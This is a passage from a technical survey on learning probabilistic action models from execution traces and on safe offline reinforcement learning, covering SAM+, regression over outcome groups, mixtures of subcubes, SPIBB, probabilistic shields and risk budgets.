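If p already holds, {p, q} and {q} lead to the same next state, so the record doesn't show which one occurred. Paint/Polish has the same ambiguity. Painting either just paints the object (probability 0.6), paints and scratches it (0.3), or does nothing (0.1). If the object already has a scratch, the first two outcomes look the same.

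Simple counting therefore gives wrong estimates. Suppose a and b are 0.3, c is 0.4, and the traces contain 100 uses with neither literal true and 900 with p true. About 30 of the first group and 540 of the second show q appearing without a change in p. A learner that counted all of these as {q} would estimate b at 0.57, nearly twice its real value. It could discard the 900 ambiguous uses, but with only 100 left, the margin of each estimate would be 0.12 instead of 0.04 (with δ = 0.1).

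Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. If p was true before every recorded use of the action, the learner keeps p as a precondition, so the planner only needs the sum a + b, which the traces provide. The ambiguity matters when the traces come from several kinds of state, each of which reveals different sums.

### Regression when the outcomes are known

Walsh and colleagues, in work first presented in 2009, noticed that these sums make the task a linear regression problem. Their method assumes that the effect sets and preconditions are known and only the probabilities are missing. Before each use of an action, the learner groups the outcomes that would look the same in the current state. For each group it writes a vector x, with a 1 for every outcome in the group and a 0 for every other outcome. The group's probability is then xᵀθ, where θ is the list of unknown probabilities. After the action,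 the learner assigns y = 1 to the group that occurred and y = 0 to the others. With

Q = (I + Σ xxᵀ)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and the sum covers all the vectors so far, its estimate is θ̂ = Q · Σ xy.

The learner also has to know when not to trust the estimate. It computes the length ‖Qx‖, which is small if the earlier data bear on x, and answers "I don't know" if the length exceeds a threshold. Here are some values for the action with outcomes {p, q}, {q} and no effect:

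| Recorded uses | Probability the learner has to predict | ‖Qx‖ |
|---|---|---|
| 300 with only p true | q appears when p is true (a + b) | 0.002 |
| 300 with only p true | Only q appears when neither is true (b) | 0.71 |
| 300 with only p true, 300 with only q true | Only q appears when neither is true (b) | 0.004 |

In the second row, more uses of the same kind would never bring the value below 0.7, because they give no information about how a + b divides into a and b. In the third row, the learner has never seen a state with neither literal, but it can predict what will happen there because the uses with p true give a + b, those with q true give a, and the difference is b.

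Walsh and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction the learner makes is within ε of the truth. For n possible outcomes, it answers "I don't know" at most on the order of

(n/ε⁴) · log²(n/(δε))

times. In Paint/Polish with a single object, they compared it with a learner that estimates separate probabilities for every way of grouping the outcomes. Over 1,000 runs, the regression learned much faster, since each observation also informs predictions for states where the outcomes group differently. They found the same in a small maze where the agent sometimes slips sideways, and where staying put could mean that it hit either of two walls.

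Their agent learns by acting, and it explores actions whose effects it doesn't yet know. When some probabilities are unknown, the planner assigns all the remaining probability to whichever of the unknown outcomes has the best next state. The agent then tries the action and observes the result. An offline learner that has to be safe would need to do the opposite, but it could still use the test for whether the probabilities are known, and forbid an action wherever the answer is "I don't know".

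The bigger obstacle is the assumption that the effect sets are known. Walsh and colleagues note that learning them is NP-hard in general, and suggest a heuristic that starts with all possible effect sets and looks for a solution in which few have positive probability. They also say that listing the possibilities could work when there are very few. Deng and Juba's polynomial bound is consistent with this, since it applies only when k is a fixed constant.

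### When the list of outcomes is unknown

Without the list, the trick in the third row of that table stops working. Consider two actions:

- Action A produces {p, q} or nothing, each with probability 1/2.
- Action B produces {p} or {q}, each with probability 1/2.

When neither p nor q is true, action A makes both true half the time and otherwise changes nothing, while action B always makes exactly one of them true, each with equal probability. If one literal is already true, the other becomes true half the time under either action, so no number of traces from such states can distinguish A from B. But when neither is true, a plan to get p without q works half the time with B and never with A.

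SAM's rule for preconditions would allow the action in that state, because p and q were each absent before some recorded use, so neither remains as a precondition. The learner therefore needs a stricter test that permits the action if p or q is true and forbids it if both are false. A plain list of required literals can't express that condition. Deng and Juba's safety claim is about the states in which an action is permitted, so it doesn't rule out such a test.

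The following argument for why a small k makes the problem manageable is not from Deng and Juba, whose algorithm may work quite differently. For any group of literals, we can estimate the chance that the drawn effect set contains the whole group by looking only at the uses of the action before which all of them were absent. The estimate is the share of those uses after which all of them are present. For a single literal, this is the frequency that SAM+ already uses. For the pair p and q, it is 1/2 under action A and 0 under action B, so pairs are enough to distinguish the two actions.

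When an action has four possible effect sets, the probabilities of single literals and pairs may not be enough to determine the probabilities of the sets. One action might produce {p, q}, {p, r}, {q, r} or the empty set, each with probability 1/4, while another produces {p}, {q}, {r} or {p, q, r}, also with probability 1/4 each. For both actions, each literal appears with probability 1/2 and each pair with probability 1/4. The probability that all three literals appear together is 0 for the first action and 1/4 for the second.

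Groups of more than 1 + log₂ k literals are never needed to distinguish two candidate models with k effect sets each. The two models have at most 2k effect sets between them, while a group of d literals has 2^d possible patterns of presence and absence. If 2^d is greater than 2k, at least one pattern occurs in no effect set of either model, so its probability is zero in both. This gives an equation that determines the probability of the whole group from the probabilities of the smaller groups. Two models that assign the same probabilities to all groups of at most 1 + log₂ k literals therefore assign the same probability to every group.

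For 30 fluents and k = 4, this leaves 34,280 groups of up to three literals, compared with about 200 trillion possible effect sets. The argument also suggests a test that permits an action in a state only if every small group of literals absent from that state was also absent together before enough recorded uses of the action. With groups of one, this is SAM's rule for preconditions. With pairs, it correctly forbids actions A and B in states where both literals are false.

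This only establishes what could be learned from exact frequencies. Real traces give estimates, and an algorithm has to find the effect sets from them without letting the estimation errors grow too large.

### Mixtures of subcubes

*Beyond the Low-Degree Algorithm* (Chen and Moitra, 2019) solves this harder part for a related problem that involves mixtures of subcubes. A subcube is a set of n-bit strings in which some bits are fixed and the others are free. To sample from a mixture of k subcubes, one picks a subcube at random, according to fixed weights, then sets each free bit by a fair coin flip. An effect set is similar, since it fixes some fluents and leaves the rest as they were. If the states before an action were uniformly random, the states after it would follow a mixture of k subcubes.

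Chen and Moitra's learner receives only the final strings, so it cannot distinguish a bit that was left free from one that was fixed at 0 half the time and at 1 the other half. Different mixtures can therefore produce the same distribution. Chen and Moitra look only for a mixture whose distribution is close to the true one, rather than trying to recover the real subcubes. This can also be enough for planning, where the learned effect sets need not be the real ones, provided they predict the right next states wherever the model permits the action.

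Chen and Moitra prove that the probabilities for groups of up to 2 log k bits determine the whole distribution of a mixture of k subcubes, whereas many other mixtures with k components require groups of a size proportional to k. They stress that this result is only the first step. Their algorithm builds up a collection of bit groups whose probabilities carry independent information about the mixture. When it can't extend the collection, it looks for a small set of bits to hold fixed. Samples that agree on those bits and on the bits already in the collection come from a mixture of fewer subcubes, so the algorithm can start again on a simpler problem.

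The running time grows as n^O(log k), which is polynomial for fixed k, and the number of samples grows only with a power of log n. But both bounds leave out a factor that depends only on k and is of the order of k^(k³), which is already 7.6 trillion for k = 3. Chen and Moitra did not try to reduce this factor, so the actual running time and number of samples may be far lower. Still, an algorithm that is "polynomial for constant k" can be of little practical use to a designer with a real domain.

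Learning from traces is easier in one way, because each action triple includes the state before the action. If a fluent kept its value in every use of the action, whatever that value was, then the action did not affect it. Learning from traces is harder in another way, because policies reach some states often and others never, so the states before an action are far from uniformly random. Deng and Juba's abstracts do not mention subcubes, and a method for one problem will not necessarily work for the other.

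A natural extension would combine effect sets with independent effects. An action might have a few modes, such as rain and no rain, each with its own independent effects. Chen and Moitra's results suggest that this would be considerably harder to learn. If every bit may have its own probability in each component, different mixtures can have the same distribution over every group of up to about √k bits. The running time of their algorithm for this case has an exponent that grows as k² instead of log k.

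An action may also affect several separate groups of fluents, each with its own short list of outcomes. If a robot waters ten plants in one action, it may miss any of them, and each plant it reaches ends up with wet soil and a full saucer. SAM+ would wrongly treat the soil and the saucer as independent, while a single list for the whole action would need 1,024 effect sets. Merging each plant's two fluents into one variable works here, but not if each group is large. In 2022 Juba and Stern left open whether a learner can handle such actions efficiently in general.

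## Related guarantees in offline reinforcement learning

Both SAM+ and Deng and Juba's algorithm learn a model from recorded executions and leave the planning to a separate program. Offline reinforcement learning also starts from a fixed set of recordings, but it produces a policy for one task. Its two related kinds of guarantee are safe policy improvement, which ensures that a new policy is probably not much worse than the one that produced the recordings, and shielding, which blocks actions that are too risky.

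### A new policy that is probably no worse

In reinforcement learning, steps earn rewards, and a policy's return is the total it collects. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Let ρ(π) be the expected return of policy π. Given data that an old policy collected, safe policy improvement looks for a new policy with

P( ρ(new) ≥ ρ(old) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the draw of the data, as it is for SAM+, and ζ is the loss the user will accept. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, and rewards are not discounted, ρ is the probability of reaching the goal. The condition then closely resembles SAM+'s approximate completeness, with ζ in place of ε.

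*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user choose the lower limit on the return directly, and its algorithm outputs a policy below that limit with probability at most δ. The algorithm belongs to a family of methods that reweight the recorded runs by how likely the new policy would be to produce them. These methods need no model of the domain, but they work poorly on long runs. For example, if the old policy chooses between two actions by a coin toss at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first action, only about one recorded run in a million shows what the new policy would do.

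If the designers run such an algorithm repeatedly, the failure probabilities add up. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound on the probability of a failure within k rounds from 2δ to kδ. For twelve monthly updates at δ = 0.05, the bound is 60 percent. The figure for twelve SAM+ models was lower, at 46 percent, because it assumed fresh traces every month. Thomas's rounds share data, and he leaves open whether the lower figure holds for them.

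*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, an algorithm that builds a model from observed frequencies but plans with it only where there are enough data. If the recordings contain an action in a given state fewer times than a threshold, the new policy takes that action there with the same probability as the old policy. For example, suppose that in some state the old policy goes up 50 percent of the time, right 30 percent, down 15 percent and left 5 percent, and the recordings contain too few moves down and left. The new policy still goes down 15 percent of the time and left 5 percent, and it gives the other 80 percent to whichever of "up" and "right" has the higher estimated value under the model.

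The SPIBB experiment used a grid of 25 squares where a move goes in the intended direction 75 percent of the time. The old policy had an expected return of 0.4, and the best possible was 0.6. The experiment was repeated 100,000 times with new data to measure both average performance and performance in the worst 1 percent of runs. Ordinary planning with the estimated model improved on the old policy on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from large datasets. The old policy took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them, and the planner chose those that happened to have turned out well. SPIBB stayed at or above the old policy's return even in the worst 1 percent of runs, apart from slight losses when the threshold was low and the data contained only ten trajectories.

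The theory asks for far more data than the experiments used. To guarantee a loss of at most ζ without copying the old policy anywhere, each action needs

N ≥ 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln( 2|S||A| · 2^|S| / δ )

records in each state, where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and V the largest possible return. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as a planning horizon, so N grows with the square of the horizon, much as SAM+'s requirement grows with the square of the plan's length. For the grid, with γ = 0.95 and both ζ and δ at 0.1, N is about 8 million. Laroche and colleagues obtained good results with a threshold of 20. At that threshold their theorem allows a loss of about 125, although no policy can earn more than 1. The good results are therefore experimental evidence that SPIBB works, and the theorem adds nothing to them at that threshold.

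### Blocking risky actions

If the old policy was dangerous, a new policy that is no worse may be just as dangerous. A shield addresses this by checking each action before the agent takes it and replacing any that is too risky. Classical shields block every action that could lead to a bad state, which can leave almost no actions available when all of them carry some risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) instead computes the probabilities of harm and uses them to decide which actions to block.

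Even with exact probabilities, checking one action at a time does not limit the total risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* with a small example, retold here as a robot's three-stage journey. On each of the first two stages, the robot can take a shortcut with a 10 percent risk of an accident or a detour with no risk. The last stage always carries a 10 percent risk.

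| Shortcuts taken | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| One | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.271 |

Suppose the limit is 0.2, and the shield allows an action if the risk from that point on can be kept within the limit. At the first stage, it allows the shortcut because the robot could still take the detour afterwards. At the second stage, it allows the shortcut because the remaining risk is only 0.19. The robot takes both shortcuts, and the total risk exceeds the limit.

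A shield that keeps a record of the first shortcut can prevent this, but Heck and colleagues prove that when some risk is allowed, no shield can be both safe and fully permissive. In their proof, a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the allowed probability of disaster is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms stays within this limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. When the robot chooses the fatal action in one room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. Allowing the action in both rooms is therefore unsafe, and blocking it in either room interferes with a safe policy.

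Heck and colleagues instead construct shields that always stay within the limit and permit as many recorded choices as possible. In a test on managing a device's power, an agent that ignored safety had a 48 percent chance of failure. A shield that checked actions one at a time with a fixed margin did not reduce that chance. With the limit set at 5 percent, their shield reduced the risk to exactly 5 percent while allowing 85 percent of actions. All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known.

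### Shields learned from data

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a shield from recordings and combines it with SPIBB. The method computes an interval for every transition probability with Hoeffding's inequality and divides δ among the intervals, as SAM+ does. The user specifies the unsafe states and the target states. For each state and action, the algorithm finds the worst-case chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, assuming the safest choices afterwards. The shield blocks the action unless this chance exceeds 1 − θ, where θ is the risk limit.

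The shield also changes the old policy by removing blocked actions and dividing their probability equally among the allowed ones. SPIBB then improves this shielded policy and falls back on it wherever data are scarce.

Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 repetitions on each of four test domains, with δ = 0.1. The smallest domain had 26 states, and the largest, a maze based on Pac-Man with two ghosts, had about 118,000. Shielding generally raised both the average return and the average of the worst 1 percent of runs, most clearly with small datasets. In the maze, the worst 1 percent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies learned from little data avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

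The theorem probably explains little of the gain on small datasets. In the domain with 50 states and about 800 possible transitions, three records of an action give a margin of 1.27 on each side of an estimate, so the interval covers essentially every probability. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes about 480 records. The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the limit. In states where none does, the program allows the least risky action and any that are nearly as good, with no guarantee. It can still tell some actions apart because Galesloot and colleagues give it a list of possible transitions, which is enough to show that some actions cannot lead directly into a trap.

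Their guarantee also leaves out past risk, as they acknowledge. With θ = 0.2, their shield would allow both shortcuts on the three-stage journey. The experiments measure safety through returns, so they do not test the total risk directly. A negative average return proves that a policy sometimes enters unsafe states, but a policy with a positive average return may enter them too.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total risk by giving the agent a risk budget. At each step, the agent states how much risk it wants to reserve for each possible next state, and the worst-case average of these amounts must not exceed what is left. On the journey, the budget starts at 0.2. If the robot takes the first shortcut, the remaining budget b has to satisfy

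0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · b ≤ 0.2,

so b is at most 0.111. The second shortcut needs 0.19, so the shield blocks it, while the detour needs only 0.1. If the robot begins with a detour, the full 0.2 remains and it may take the second shortcut. The budget also gets around the problem of the two rooms, because the agent must commit in advance to the room in which it will use its risk.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals are correct, every policy the shield permits stays within the limit. In their experiments, shields based on intervals met the required safety level, while shields based on single estimates often missed it with small or moderate numbers of samples. Each measured rate comes from only 15 test runs per trained policy, averaged over three repetitions, so a small violation could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also drew their samples from a simulator, trying every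 action in every state, which a learner with fixed recordings cannot do.

### How these guarantees differ from SAM+'s

The three approaches use similar statistics to promise different things.

| | Safe policy improvement (SPIBB) | Shield from recordings (Galesloot and colleagues) | SAM+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One reward | One set of unsafe and target states; one reward | Any goal |
| Model | Separate counts for each state and action | Separate intervals for each transition between states | One interval for each action and literal |
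| What counts as unsafe | A return more than ζ below the old policy's | An action with too high a risk of reaching a bad state | An inapplicable action, or an interval that misses the true probability |
| Assumptions about the data | The old policy collected them and is known | Possible transitions and unsafe states are known; the old policy can be estimated | Traces come from policies for randomly drawn problems; effects are independent |
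| What δ covers | Data that lead to too large a loss | Data that give at least one wrong interval | Data that give at least one wrong interval |

In the realistic set of coffee traces, half the robots take an umbrella, and about 50 percent of all runs succeed. Safe policy improvement compares a new policy's success rate with that 50 percent. A shield that treats "wet" as a bad state blocks the robot from leaving without an umbrella if the allowed probability of getting wet is well below 0.9. SAM+ allows the action and leaves the planner to calculate the risk.

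If the goal changes, the designers can run SPIBB again with a new reward, but its guarantee is still relative to the old policy. That policy may earn almost nothing under the new reward, so the guarantee may be of little use. A shield remains valid under a new reward as long as the unsafe and target states stay the same. SAM+'s intervals remain valid for any goal.

The reinforcement learning methods take the available actions in each state as given, while SAM+ has to work them out from the traces. SPIBB has a similar safeguard, in that the new policy never takes an action in a state where the old policy never takes it. This safeguard applies to each state separately, whereas SAM+'s learned preconditions can allow an action in a state that no trace contains.

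SPIBB's proof also assumes that the old policy collected the data. When Laroche and colleagues used data from a random policy, SPIBB still beat its competitors, but it was not completely safe with 20 or fewer recorded runs and a threshold of 10 or below. SAM+ doesn't require knowledge of the policies behind its traces, but its safety depends on the assumption that effects are independent. A separate table for each state, estimated from experience, avoids that assumption and would reflect the fact that polishing strips the paint.

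As with SAM+, the δ of the other two methods does not cover bad luck in a single run.

### A million states

Twenty fluents give 2^20, or 1,048,576, states. With ten actions, a learner that treats every state separately has to learn about 10.5 million state-action pairs. SAM+ has 400 intervals, one for each pair of 40 literals and ten actions. The table compares the two approaches for a dataset of one million recorded steps, spread evenly over the actions. The last two rows use a horizon or average plan length of 20 steps, an accepted loss of 0.1 and δ = 0.1.

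| | Every state separate | SAM+ |
|---|---|---|
| Items to learn about | 10.5 million | 400 |
| Average records per item | 0.1 | 50,000 |
| Records needed per item, random effects | 233 billion | 288 million |
| Records needed per item, effects always or never seen | 233 billion | 33,000 |

Each action has 100,000 recorded uses and every state lacks half of the literals, which gives the 50,000 records. That is enough for effects that always or never occur, but far too few to reach the bound for random effects. At 50,000 records, the margin for a random effect is just under 0.01.

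The figure of 233 billion is so large partly because the general formula allows an action to lead to any of the million states. If each action had at most four known next states, about 7 million records per item would be enough. SAM+ needs more records than that for a random effect, but the learner would need 7 million for each of 10.5 million items, or about 74 trillion steps in all. SAM+ would need roughly 6 billion steps, provided each literal is absent half the time.

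The difference is clear when a fluent affects none of the actions. Suppose the designers add one for whether the office light is on. The number of states doubles, and each per-state count splits into one for "light on" and one for "light off". SAM+ adds 20 intervals and does not split its existing counts, although it learns an unnecessary precondition if the light was always on in the traces.

Real policies visit only a small share of the possible states, which is why separate counts could work in the maze with 118,000 states. SPIBB also copes with missing data by copying the old policy, but it can improve very little if most states have few records. Laroche and colleagues tried another way of sharing data in a simulated helicopter task with continuous positions and speeds. They used a neural network to learn the policy and counted each record partly towards nearby states. With a high enough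 threshold, this version improved on the old policy on average and in the worst 10 percent of runs. Their guarantee covers only finite tables of states, so it does not cover this version.

### Learning by trying unknown actions

A learner that is allowed to act in the domain can fill the gaps in its data, but it makes mistakes along the way. A well-known example is R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002). It treats an action in a given state as unknown until it has tried it a set number of times, and assumes that unknown actions lead to the highest possible reward. Its plans therefore either earn a nearly optimal return or lead it to try unknown actions, which gives it more data about them. With high probability, the number of steps on which R-max does much worse than the best policy is at most polynomial in the number of states and actions.

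That guarantee limits the number of bad steps but not their severity. If R-max has to try each action 100 times, it will send the coffee robot out without an umbrella 100 times from the same starting state, and the robot will get wet about 90 times. This is harmless in a simulator, but for the nano-robots inside a patient, even one attempt might be too dangerous.

Laroche and colleagues call their method pessimistic, the opposite of this optimism about the unknown. Exploration can also answer questions that the traces don't, such as whether a wet robot can buy coffee. Aineto and Scala note that, with fixed effects, optimistic models can use failed attempts as well as successful ones. An agent that explores is also not limited to what earlier policies achieved.

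Some learners can explore safely, but they need safe actions to start from. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, start with a set of controls known to be safe and add others when confidence bounds show that they are safe too. Their method assumes that the dynamics are smooth, so that similar controls have similar effects. This assumption suits a motor whose power can be raised gradually, but it does not apply easily to fluents. A robot either has its umbrella or doesn't, so the learner has no intermediate action to try before leaving without it.
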